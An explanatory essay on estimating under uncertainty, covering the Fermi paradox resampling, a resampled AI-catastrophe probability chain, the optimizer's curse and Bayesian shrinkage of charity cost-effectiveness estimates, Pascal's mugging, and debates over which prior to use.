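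Impossible draws, meaning probabilities above 100 percent, strongly affect the mean even when they make up only 4 percent of the total, because they are the largest values. For example, suppose five probabilities are multiplied together, each with a range of 1 to 100 percent and 5 percent of its draws above 100 percent. Redrawing every impossible value cuts the mean of the product about tenfold and roughly halves the median. Modellers can avoid the problem by choosing a distribution that stays between 0 and 1, such as the beta distribution that Denkenberger and colleagues use for the yearly chance of nuclear war. Some of the very large means in the earlier cases are possible only for factors with no upper limit, such as the number of people a programme might benefit.

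### The empty galaxy

The Drake equation, a well-known example from astronomy, estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven uncertain factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Many published estimates are large, so the absence of any sign of other civilisations looks like a paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi had asked about that absence in 1950.

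Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using point estimates. In their toy model, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and would be empty with a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴. In a simulation that draws each factor at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

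The mean is still 100 civilisations in the second calculation, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, but the median is only about 9. A few draws with thousands of civilisations raise the mean, while many others have hardly any. A very low value for any one of the nine factors is enough to leave the galaxy with no civilisations.

Sandberg and colleagues then repeated the exercise with real inputs. Published estimates of the number of civilisations span 11 orders of magnitude, and 64 percent of them exceed 100. The researchers repeatedly picked one published value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied the seven together. The products had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and 30 percent of them were below one. The method treats disagreement among scientists as a measure of their uncertainty, which is convenient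 but not obviously right, since researchers may copy each other's figures or share a blind spot.

For this reason they also based a set of ranges on their own reading of the science. They gave most factors a spread of one to three orders of magnitude, and eight to the lifetime of a civilisation. For the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, they chose a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per planet. The resulting distribution for the number of civilisations had a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32, with a 52 percent chance that the expected number was below one.

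These results depend almost entirely on the one very uncertain factor, the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance was still 41 percent. Raising the middle of the origin-of-life range by ten orders of magnitude also made little difference, because ten is small compared with 50. Someone who thinks chemists know enough to rule out most of that range can reasonably reject the second set of results, but the toy model would still be a valid warning about point estimates.

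The product of the seven factors was not lognormal, because there were so few of them and one was much wider than the rest. Its logarithm had a main hump and a long tail on the low side. The central limit theorem applies to many factors of comparable width, so an analyst with five to seven uneven ones should simulate the product and check the shape of its distribution. Sandberg and colleagues also tested two ways in which the factors might be linked, such as life spreading from one planet to another, and found a modest effect.

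### The same method applied to AI

Forecasters also often estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by multiplying a chain of factors. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates applied the astronomers' resampling method to a six-step chain adapted from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The steps include alignment turning out to be hard, some AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, and this power-seeking growing until humanity permanently loses control. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step given the steps before it.

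Combining the answers within each step and multiplying the six results gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty were 50 percent or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, and his main conclusion was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

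The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. It is close to a typical draw. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products was about 9.7 percent, six times as high. Multiplying the ordinary means of the six steps gives nearly the same mean without simulation.

Critics of the essay replied that a funder needs the ordinary mean. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The overall probability is then about 10 percent, while the geometric mean is about 1.4 percent. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth in either case would lower it by 0.01 percentage points in the first and 2 in the second. The average reduction is about 1 percentage point, which is a tenth of the ordinary mean. A funder who used the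 geometric mean would undervalue the programme about sevenfold.

This reply is correct for anyone who maximises expected value, meaning the average good over all the possibilities, weighted by probability. It doesn't apply to the galaxy example, where the question was how surprising an empty sky should be. That depends on how often the product is very low. A donor wants to know how much good a dollar does on average, and many low draws can leave that average nearly unchanged if a few are high enough.

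The usual reason for relying on the mean, that results average out over many repetitions, is weak when distributions are very wide. A foundation making grants like the hundredfold case would need well over a million independent grants before its average result settled near the mean, and no foundation will make that many. A donor who still relies on the mean must value a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives as much as saving one life for certain. Many philanthropists accept this, but it is a value judgement that does not follow from the arithmetic.

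Other objections concerned the resampling itself. Picking each step from a different respondent treats the answers as unrelated, although someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. When each respondent's own six answers are multiplied together, the mean across respondents is about 17.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent after resampling. If one imaginary forecaster gives every step a 10 percent chance and another gives every step 99 percent, their overall figures are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers step by step gives a mean of less than 3 percent. If they disagree because they have different pictures of the world, one picture is probably closer to the truth, and the mixed chains match neither. Bates replied that most of the steps were only weakly correlated, and judged that ignoring the correlations might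 understate the risk but not overturn the overall pattern.

The results were also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, his central figure rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. Low answers affect the product more than high ones because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. An answer of 1 percent at one step cuts the product a hundredfold, and even an answer of 100 percent at the next step leaves it that low.

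A deeper disagreement is about the chain's assumption that every step must happen for a catastrophe to occur, which means each extra step can only lower the estimated risk. If there are several separate routes to catastrophe, a model that included them would give a higher figure. Bates tested a shorter chain of four steps, which made very low risks less common but hardly changed the central figure. He acknowledged that he had found only one published model detailed enough to use, and that a full test of other structures would need a separate study.

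The spread of possible risks matters to a funder who can investigate before committing money. If the risk is either 0.1 or 20 percent, finding out which could be worth more than any programme that treats it as 10 percent. Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and that the most informative question to investigate was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take control. He also thought that most programmes that were cost-effective at the higher estimates of risk would remain so at his own.

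## How a prior belief corrects a noisy estimate

Smith and Winkler's method, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism" in *The optimizer's curse*, corrects the estimates before ranking them. The analyst specifies a prior over the options' true values and how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives a posterior for each option. The decision-maker ranks the options by their posterior means rather than by the raw estimates. Gelman, Rogard and Lu used much the same remedy in their paper, as Gelman recounts in *The optimizer's curse*.

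Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, brought Bayesian adjustment to philanthropy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who think they can act on a very rough estimate as it stands because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him.

### A rating formula for beer

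Karnofsky starts with online reviews. A new restaurant has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by its users' reviews, published a formula for such cases:

weighted rating = (v ÷ (v + m)) × R + (m ÷ (v + m)) × C

R is the beer's average review and v is the number of reviews. C is the average across the whole list, then 3.66, and m is a number the site had set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88. With the same settings, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

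BeerAdvocate gave no reason for setting m to 10 rather than 1 or 100. In principle, m should equal the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality among beers, so 10 is right if the standard deviation of reviews of one beer is about three times the standard deviation of true quality among beers. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger m, and that lowering it let little-known beers with high ratings overtake mainstream ones at the top of the list.

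### The shrinkage formula

Nobody reviews a charity's good per dollar two hundred times, so Karnofsky replaces the number of reviews with the size of the estimate error. Suppose the prior is a normal curve with mean p and standard deviation t. An analyst then produces an estimate x, whose error is normal with a standard deviation of s. Amodei's result is that the posterior is also a normal curve, with:

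posterior mean = (p ÷ t² + x ÷ s²) ÷ (1 ÷ t² + 1 ÷ s²)

posterior variance = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ t² + 1 ÷ s²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The same formula is easier to read in another form:

posterior mean = p + w × (x − p), where w = t² ÷ (t² + s²)

The donor should move from the prior mean toward the estimate by a fraction w of the distance between them. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the prior, w is a half. If the noise has twice the standard deviation, w falls to a fifth, and if it has half, w rises to four fifths. Karnofsky illustrates this with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. When the standard deviation of the error is 1, the posterior mean is 5. When it is 10, the posterior mean is about 0.1, so the estimate has almost no effect.

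This correction removes the optimizer's curse only if the prior and the noise figures are right. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the estimates an analyst might have produced for a programme with a given true value, but the donor knows the estimate and not the true value. The posterior mean is the average true value among programmes that would have produced that estimate. Picking the highest posterior mean adds no upward error, because the donor chose on the basis of the estimates and the posterior already takes them into account.

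The formula can also predict the size of the curse. In titotal's simulation of thirty programmes, the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors one of 50, so w is 0.8. The estimates then have a standard deviation of about 112 lives, and the highest of the thirty should be about 228 lives above the average programme. A fifth of that difference, or 46 lives, should be error, and titotal found about 50.

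### When the ranking changes

If every estimate is equally noisy and every programme has the same prior, w is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then moves each estimate the same fraction of the way toward the same point, so the ranking doesn't change. The donor funds the same programme as before but expects less from it.

Unequal noise can change the ranking. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with the number of coins inside plus an error. The first box is labeled 50 and has zero error. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of their errors is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so the first box has the most.

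Someone who knew only the numbers and the dice could have avoided the mistake. The dice alone would give the nine numbers a standard deviation of about 8.2, and their actual standard deviation is about 8.5. Nearly all the differences between them are therefore probably noise, so w is about 0.07. The formula moves the 60 down to about 49, just under the certain 50. Karnofsky does a rougher version of this check when he asks how much of the variation in a set of charity estimates is likely to be real.

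### The invented example, solved

The donor with one grant has an estimate of 1,000 for the alignment programme, with noise of two orders of magnitude, and an estimate of 30 for the resilience programme, with noise of half an order. Suppose the donor's prior for both is lognormal, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. This means the donor expects half of all such programmes to be worse than the benchmark charity, and about two thirds to be within a factor of ten of it. The next section discusses whether this prior is sensible.

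The formula applies to the base-10 logarithms of the estimates. The alignment estimate is 3 and has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, so its posterior is centred on 0.6. The resilience estimate is 1.48 and has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its posterior is centred on 1.18. Raising 10 to these posterior values gives the medians. The means follow from the rule for lognormal quantities, after multiplying each standard deviation by 2.3 to convert it from orders of magnitude to natural logarithms.

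| | Alignment | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1,000 | 30 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Centre of the posterior, in orders of magnitude | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior, in orders of magnitude | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Posterior median | 4 | 15 |
| Posterior mean | 33 | 26 |
| Mean with no prior | 40 million | 58 |

The alignment programme's raw estimate is 33 times that of the resilience programme. Resilience has the higher posterior median, by a factor of almost 4, but alignment has the higher posterior mean, by a factor of about 1.3. If the two errors are independent, there is only a 28 percent chance that the alignment programme is the better one, despite its higher mean.

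The median and the mean give different results because the alignment estimate is so noisy that the donor relies mostly on the prior, which has a median of 1 but a mean of about 14. On a log scale, the correction pulls each programme's median toward 1 and its mean toward 14. The prior has four fifths of the weight in the alignment programme's corrected value but only one fifth in the resilience programme's, so the choice between median and mean affects the alignment programme much more.

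A donor who maximises expected value needs the mean impact. When Karnofsky suggested measuring impact by the logarithm of lives saved, the philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in the comments on a later post of Karnofsky's. If a donor valued outcomes on that scale, saving 100 lives for certain would be only as good as an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, which saves 505 lives on average. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should value lives that way and said that his method did not require it. That is correct as long as the donor uses logarithms only for the shrinkage, then converts back and takes the mean.

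Karnofsky has not always taken that last step. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he uses medians because distributions with very heavy tails gave him unrealistically high means, though he adds that his qualitative points also hold for means. His general point that a very uncertain estimate should have little influence holds here for both the median and the mean, since the alignment figure falls from 40 million to 33. But the choice between them still determines which programme ranks first.

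His worry about means is reasonable, because the alignment programme's lead depends on a small chance of very high value. About two thirds of its posterior mean comes from the 5 percent chance that it is worth more than about 118 times the benchmark. The posterior probability that it is worth more than 1,000 times the benchmark is about one in 270. If the donor decided that no programme could be worth that much, the alignment programme's mean would fall to about 24, below the resilience programme's 26.

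The result also depends on whether the analyst's errors average out in logarithms or in plain units. Guy Srinivasan, commenting on the 2011 post, noticed that Amodei's derivation assumed both at once, which is impossible. Another commenter took Amodei to mean logarithms. Srinivasan redid the calculation for plain units and found that very noisy estimates still could not produce large corrected values. The size of the correction does change, however, and the posterior means in the example would be about 277 for alignment and 44 for resilience. With noise that large, an analyst whose errors average out in plain units will usually report a figure far below the truth and occasionally one far above it, so a reading of 1,000 is stronger evidence of a high true value than it seems. Few analysts who multiply guesses together could say which kind of error they make.

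Even so, the formula is better than a rule of thumb. Karnofsky complains that people who sense that an estimate is too optimistic often multiply it by an arbitrary figure, such as 1, 10 or 20 percent. In the example, the right multiplier for the mean is about 3 percent for alignment and 86 percent for resilience. No single discount would be right for both, because the right one depends on the noise, the prior and how far the estimate is from the prior.

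### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. Even if the victim is 99.99 percent certain that the threat is false, multiplying the remaining 0.01 percent by a large enough number of people gives an enormous expected harm, so a victim who acts on expected harm has to hand over the money. Karnofsky had met many people who similarly argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

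His answer uses the shrinkage formula. He measures the value of actions in standard deviations of the prior, with an average action at 0, and calls the claimed value X. He then assumes that a wild claim has an error as large as the claim itself, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. With p = 0, t = 1, x = X and s = X, the formula becomes:

posterior mean = (X ÷ X²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

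For large X, the formula gives just under 1 ÷ X, so a bigger threat deserves less attention. If the mugger claims an effect of a million standard deviations, the formula gives a value of about one millionth. The 0.01 percent calculation gives 100, far more than any ordinary action could be worth, so even a cautious-sounding discount of 99.99 percent is much too small.

The corrected value peaks at 0.5 when X is 1, then falls as X increases. The corrected value of a claim this rough is therefore never more than half a standard deviation above average.

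In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky extended the argument to repeated estimates. If K analysts independently arrive at the figure X, each with an error of X, their average has an error of X ÷ √K, and the corrected value becomes K × X ÷ (K + X²). The peak moves to X = √K, and its height rises to √K ÷ 2.

| Claimed value X | One estimate | 4 independent estimates | 100 independent estimates |
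|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

With one estimate, a claim of 10 is worth less after adjustment than a claim of 1. With a hundred independent estimates, a claim of 10 is worth five times as much as a claim of 1. Karnofsky concludes that donors should concentrate on comparing the figures when the information is good, and on getting better information when it is poor. He thinks GiveWell does this when it checks a charity's story from many sides.

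By the same arithmetic, if four independent analysts in the invented example had each put the alignment programme at 1,000, the noise in their average would be one order of magnitude instead of two. The posterior median would rise from 4 to 32, and the programme would rank first by the median as well as the mean. But Karnofsky points out that different estimates of the same programme tend to share data and simplifications. If the four analysts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the median would rise only to about 7, and even an unlimited number of such analysts could not raise it above 10. A fifth spreadsheet with the same assumed probability of an AI catastrophe would therefore add little. Karnofsky would rather look for tests that the programme's claims could fail.

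### How far the mugging result extends

The fall in the curve depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. Ord doubted that it should grow so fast, and suggested X ÷ 2 or the square root of X instead. With an error of X ÷ 2, the curve keeps its shape but peaks at X = 2 with a height of 1, as it does with four independent estimates. With an error of √X, the corrected value is X ÷ (X + 1), which rises toward 1 and never falls. With an error of fixed size, the corrected value rises without limit. In general, larger claims lead to lower corrected values only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim.

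Karnofsky defends the stronger assumption for back-of-the-envelope figures. When the error equals the claim, there is always a 16 percent chance that the true value is average or worse, however large the claim, and he sees no reason why a more extravagant figure should lower that chance. He says that if he had calculated that mosquito nets could save a life at a cost of $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake at once. The deworming spreadsheet is a real example, because its figure looked so good largely because of errors.

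Another reader, Ron Noble, objected that under this assumption, the better a charity looks, the more probability the donor must give to its being the worst charity ever. Karnofsky answered that this is true of a normal distribution but not a lognormal one, and that adapting the model to logarithms is trivial.

The mathematics carries over to a logarithmic scale, but the assumption that error grows with the claim then means that larger claims are uncertain by more orders of magnitude. If estimates of a thousand and a million are both uncertain by a factor of a hundred, their noise is the same, and the larger claim remains more attractive after the correction. In the invented example, raising the alignment estimate to a million without changing its noise would raise the posterior mean from 33 to about 132.

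Suppose instead that the noise in orders of magnitude does equal the claim in orders of magnitude. Under the donor's prior, the posterior median then peaks at about 3 times the benchmark, for a claim of 10 times, and falls back toward 1 as the claim grows. The posterior mean peaks at about 22, for a claim near 500, and falls only to 14, the mean of the prior. The donor would value the mugger's threat about as much as a programme they had never looked into. They would still reject the mugging, since they have many such programmes to choose from, but this result is milder than the original formula's.

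Karnofsky also argues that the result does not depend on normal distributions. A sufficiently uncertain estimate spreads its probability almost evenly over the range that is plausible under the prior, so it gives donors little reason to shift their belief toward any part of it. He admitted in 2011 that he had not proved this for every reasonable prior, and priors with heavy tails are the hard case.

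In the 2014 paper, Karnofsky explains that the prior concerns the expected value a better-informed analyst would calculate for a programme, not the programme's actual outcome. He compares two bets that each pay $100 if they succeed. One depends on a fair coin, and the other on whether a little-known business goes public, which the investor guesses is 60 percent likely but lowers to 50 percent to be safe. Both bets have an estimated expected value of $50. More information would hardly change the estimate for the coin but might greatly change the estimate for the business, so only the business estimate needs much shrinkage.

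A low chance of success is therefore not enough reason to shrink an estimate. Karnofsky says he would pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse a dollar to a stranger who claimed to offer the same thing. He adds that he has long considered reducing the risk of global catastrophe a promising cause, and that his argument does not settle where anyone should give. The invented alignment programme loses most of its estimated value because nobody can say whether its chance of success is one in a hundred or one in a million. An alignment grant with a well-understood one-in-a-thousand chance would keep nearly all of its estimated value.

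### Counting the prior twice

The formula is meant for a raw estimate that nobody has yet adjusted using general knowledge. If the estimate is already an analyst's considered belief, it includes a prior, and shrinking it counts the prior twice.

Suppose an analyst multiplies some inputs and gets 1,000, then remembers how seldom programmes turn out that well and reports 4. A donor who treats the 4 as a raw estimate with noise of two orders of magnitude will shrink it again, to about 1.3. The mistake can be larger when the analyst reports a full distribution. If the analyst had weighed everything they knew and still believed the median was 1,000, with a spread of two orders of magnitude, the right median would be 1,000 and the right mean 40 million. The donor could still disagree with that belief, but they would need to argue about its basis instead of applying the formula.

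The same mistake can happen when a donor combines several opinions. Suppose four analysts each have an independent reading of 1,000, and each shrinks it toward the prior and reports 4. The average of their reports is 4, but the right median for someone with all four readings is 32, because the prior should be applied only once and each analyst has already applied it. Surveys of experts have this risk, since experts usually report beliefs, which already include a prior.

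Most real estimates probably already include some adjustment toward a prior. An input such as the share of harm averted often comes from an expert who has already thought about how such projects tend to go, while the final product of all the inputs may never have been compared with anything. Such an estimate should be shrunk toward the prior, but by less than a raw reading would be. One way to tell whether a figure is a raw reading is to ask the analyst what they would have reported if the spreadsheet had given a figure a hundred times higher. If they would have reported the higher figure, the original is a raw reading.

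The spread of a list of estimates is another clue to whether they have been corrected, because raw readings vary more than true values and considered beliefs vary less. With the donor's prior and noise of two orders of magnitude, raw readings across many programmes would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 orders of magnitude, while the medians of the considered beliefs would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the figures in a published list differ by factors of many thousands, the analysts probably have not corrected them, unless they think the programmes truly differ that much.

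One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether its lesson was simply not to mistake an unbiased estimate for a posterior belief. Another replied that separate Bayesian estimates would also be subject to the optimizer's curse if each one left out information that bears on all the options. An analyst who has correctly included all the relevant information needs no further adjustment for the curse.

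### Whether expected value is to blame

Ord's main objection to the 2011 post was that Karnofsky had conflated the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value with the question of how to calculate that value. Ord considered the rule of choosing the highest expected value fairly uncontroversial for this kind of decision, as long as the calculation is right. He thought Karnofsky was right to criticise the use of raw figures in place of properly calculated expected values. Ord gave the example of a person who scores 150 on an IQ test. Since the average score is 100, the best guess for a second test is below 150, and anyone who predicts 150 has miscalculated the expected score.

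Karnofsky accepted the logical point. He aims to maximise expected good himself, and he agreed with a commenter that the post, read carefully, does not argue against doing so. But he did not accept that Ord's organisation, Giving What We Can, was making the correction. Its recommendations seemed to follow the order of the cost-effectiveness figures in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. Will Crouch, also of Giving What We Can, had argued that a deworming charity would be an excellent choice even if it wasted 26 percent of its money, because the cost per healthy year of life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. That calculation allows for waste but not for error in the $3.40 figure, in which GiveWell soon afterwards found five mistakes. Ord replied that his group did informally weight such figures toward a prior, and that it quoted the raw numbers because it had no other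 computed numbers.

Ord is right on the principle, and both sides said so. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can do the calculation well enough for it to guide them. Amodei argued that expected value may be the right goal but a bad working method, because explicit calculations of it are usually too hard to do well. He compared relying on them to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is possible in principle but useless in practice. He wrote that he had meant his formula to show that raw estimates are misleading, and that using it for an exact correction is much harder. Karnofsky agreed, and he prefers to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it, because a formula that is too rough leaves out most of what a person knows.

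Nick Beckstead thought that a donor's best expected-value calculation, once checked for mistakes and absurd results, should be by far the most important input into a large decision. Jonah Sinick also defended calculation. He argued that programmes plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude and that intuition is bad at noticing such differences. He expected calculation to be most useful for choosing among efforts against global catastrophes and for comparing those efforts with international aid. Amodei disagreed about catastrophes, saying that in 2011 people understood most future threats too poorly for a detailed model to help.

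The invented example gives some support to each side. The donor would probably not have guessed by intuition alone that an estimate of 1,000 should shrink to a few dozen while an estimate of 30 should barely move. But the final comparison, 33 against 26, is so close that a small change in the prior would reverse it, and no one can justify a prior that precisely.

One alternative needs no prior. Ben-Haim, whose notes summarise Smith and Winkler's remedy, asks where the probability distributions would come from. He proposes that the decision-maker instead set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that could fall furthest short of its estimate, relative to its own uncertainty, and still meet that minimum. For a single choice, the margin is (estimate − minimum) ÷ noise. On the logarithmic scale, if the donor requires only that the programme match the benchmark charity, the margin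 is 1.5 for alignment and about 3 for resilience, so resilience is the safer choice. The two margins are equal when the minimum is about 9 times the benchmark, and above that alignment has the larger margin. The donor has to choose a minimum in place of a prior, and would still need a prior to know how much good to expect, because the method does not correct the inflated estimates.

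## Which prior to use, and what happens in its tails

The donor in the invented example assumed that the median programme was as good as the benchmark charity and that programmes varied with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Nothing so far has justified either assumption, and a donor with a different prior might fund the other programme.

### One estimate, four priors

In a comment under GiveWell's 2011 post, David Barry tried to measure how much the choice of prior affected the dispute between GiveWell and Giving What We Can. He took a round figure of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed that this figure was at the edge of the best 5 percent, which on a normal curve is 1.65 standard deviations better than the mean.

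The position of the middle then depends on how widely the charities differ. Barry read GiveWell as believing that the middle 95 percent of them span four orders of magnitude. The standard deviation is then one order of magnitude, and the median charity's cost per life is:

log₁₀(100) + 1.65 × 1 = 3.65, or about $4,500

He read Giving What We Can as believing that they span only one order of magnitude, which implies a standard deviation of a quarter of an order of magnitude and a median of about $260. A donor with the first prior would expect a typical schistosomiasis charity to be far worse than the charities GiveWell already recommended, but a donor with the second would not.

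Four days later Barry noticed that his figures did not yet take the $100 estimate into account. The table combines them with that estimate, once assuming it is fairly precise and once assuming it is very noisy. It also shows the cost per life if a donor spread money evenly over all the charities.

| Middle 95 percent of charities span | Median charity (Barry's figure) | Money spread over all charities | Corrected median, noise of half an order | Corrected median, noise of two orders |
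|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | $260 | $220 | $210 | $255 |
| 2 orders | $670 | $340 | $260 | $600 |
| 3 orders | $1,700 | $390 | $240 | $1,200 |
| 4 orders | $4,500 | $315 | $210 | $2,100 |

The four priors give nearly the same answer if the estimate is fairly precise, but their answers differ by a factor of eight if it is very noisy. The third column hardly varies because a wider prior has a worse median charity but also a few extremely good ones, which raise the average. As Barry read them, the two organisations therefore disagreed much more about the typical charity than about the average good a dollar does.

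### Which programmes count as comparable

A prior describes a reference class, the group of programmes that the donor thinks the programme being evaluated belongs to. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and pointed out that nobody has the average for any of these groups.

The choice of prior can matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) collects the cost-effectiveness datasets its author could find. The average health programme in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* gains 23 years of healthy life per $1,000, while the average British public health programme gains 1 year per £1,000. A new vaccination scheme in a middle-income country would have a very different prior mean depending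 on which set of programmes the donor thought it resembled.

Karnofsky prefers an openly stated intuition to a rough formula partly because he thinks a person's brain already draws on more reference classes than the person could name or justify. When he compared bed nets with deworming, for example, he considered that deaths are easier to verify than illness, that several randomised trials of nets agree, and that malaria has obvious symptoms. These all affect how noisy the estimate for nets is, but he could not imagine a reasonable formula that included them.

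The evidence on intuition is mixed. Tobi Fankhänel, another reader, cited 1979 work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple formulas with crude weights predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgement in many fields, because a formula treats every case consistently. Karnofsky accepted that this sometimes happens, but replied that cost-effectiveness calculations are different from such formulas, and often complicated and full of guesses. Jonah Sinick cited a study in which people who had to give reasons for their ratings of jam agreed less with professional tasters than people who simply rated it. Both findings come from fields where researchers could check judgements against some standard, but no one has had such feedback on their intuitions about preventing extinction.

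Barry still thought it worthwhile to write priors down, because doing so can reveal a basic disagreement and roughly how much it matters, and because some people's intuitions are wrong. Another reader, Brian Slesinsky, proposed avoiding the problem by imagining a contest among N charities and giving each a 1-in-N chance of being the best. Karnofsky rejected this because it throws away real information to keep the prior simple.

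### Shulman's objection to a normal prior

Karnofsky's worked examples used a normal prior. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on catastrophic risks, agreed that donors should combine a prior with the evidence, but argued that this particular prior could not be right:

1. Under a normal prior, extremely good programmes are practically impossible. If the average programme is at zero, the chance of one 17 times as good as a programme at the 90th percentile is about one in 10¹⁰⁰.
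2. Some past programmes were that much better than ordinary giving. Shulman's examples include the eradication of smallpox and the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops.
3. The evidence for these successes could be a hoax or a systematic error. That is very unlikely, but much more likely than one in 10¹⁰⁰.
4. Someone with the normal prior would therefore have to conclude that the successes did not happen, however good the records were. As they did happen, the prior is wrong.

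Data collected by 80,000 Hours allow a rough check of the prior's tail. Toby Ord estimated that smallpox eradication has saved lives at about $25 each, or around 1,000 years of healthy life per $1,000. The median programme in *Disease Control Priorities* gains 5 years per $1,000. If the values are lognormal with the spread measured in that book, one programme in ten gains more than 85 years per $1,000, and about one in 120 does at least as well as smallpox eradication. Under a normal distribution with the same median and 90th percentile, the chance of a programme doing that well is about one in 10⁵⁷.

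The second premise, however, mixes results with expectations. Karnofsky's prior concerns expected value, and because smallpox eradication could have failed, its expected value beforehand was lower than its actual result. If the campaign had an even chance of success, an expected value that high is still a one-in-10¹⁵ event under the normal curve. If it had only a one-in-ten chance, the probability is about 6 percent, which is unremarkable. Shulman's example is therefore decisive only if success was reasonably likely.

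Shulman also applies the prior to the future in his "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity could have a long and prosperous future, then at least some ways of averting catastrophe would do an enormous amount of good per dollar, because so many lives depend on them. Under a normal prior, almost certainly no programme is that good. Anyone who holds this prior must conclude that humanity will soon die out, stagnate or remain small. Shulman rejects the prior because it is absurd to reach that conclusion from a belief about charities.

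The most disputable step in the argument is inferring from a long future that there are cheap ways to protect it. Humanity might survive without help, or might face dangers that no donor can reduce. Shulman answers that some risks are well understood and that people have made progress on them, as astronomers have by tracking most of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction. Someone who gives little weight to future generations could also reject the argument, since it depends on counting their lives.

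### When the prior and the evidence clash

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related criticism of the charts in Karnofsky's post. In one of them, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 because the prior, centered on 0, and the error both have a standard deviation of 1. But 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate, so the prior and the evidence each make it almost impossible. Yudkowsky thought the right response was to notice the confusion and question the model rather than accept a compromise.

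A donor can test for such a clash before applying the formula, because estimates should vary around the prior mean with the combined spread of the true values and the noise:

surprise = (x − p) ÷ √(t² + s²)

As in the shrinkage formula, x is the estimate, p and t describe the prior, and s is the noise. In Yudkowsky's case the surprise is about 7, and a surprise that large should occur about once in a trillion estimates. If the error had a standard deviation of 10, the surprise would be about 1, which would need no explanation. In the invented example it is about 1.3 for both programmes, so neither estimate is out of line with the donor's prior.

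A donor cannot tell from a high surprise alone whether to change the prior or the estimate. Shulman trusted the evidence on smallpox and concluded that the prior was wrong, whereas the deworming figure in *Disease Control Priorities* was wrong because of errors in the spreadsheet.

### What a lognormal prior fixes

A lognormal prior accounts for the smallpox example, since an event with a one in 120 chance is not surprising when donors have hundreds of programmes to choose from. It also makes the kind of clash Yudkowsky described rarer, because a programme a thousand times as good as the median is only three standard deviations above it if the standard deviation is a factor of ten. Karnofsky told Shulman that he had not endorsed any particular distribution.

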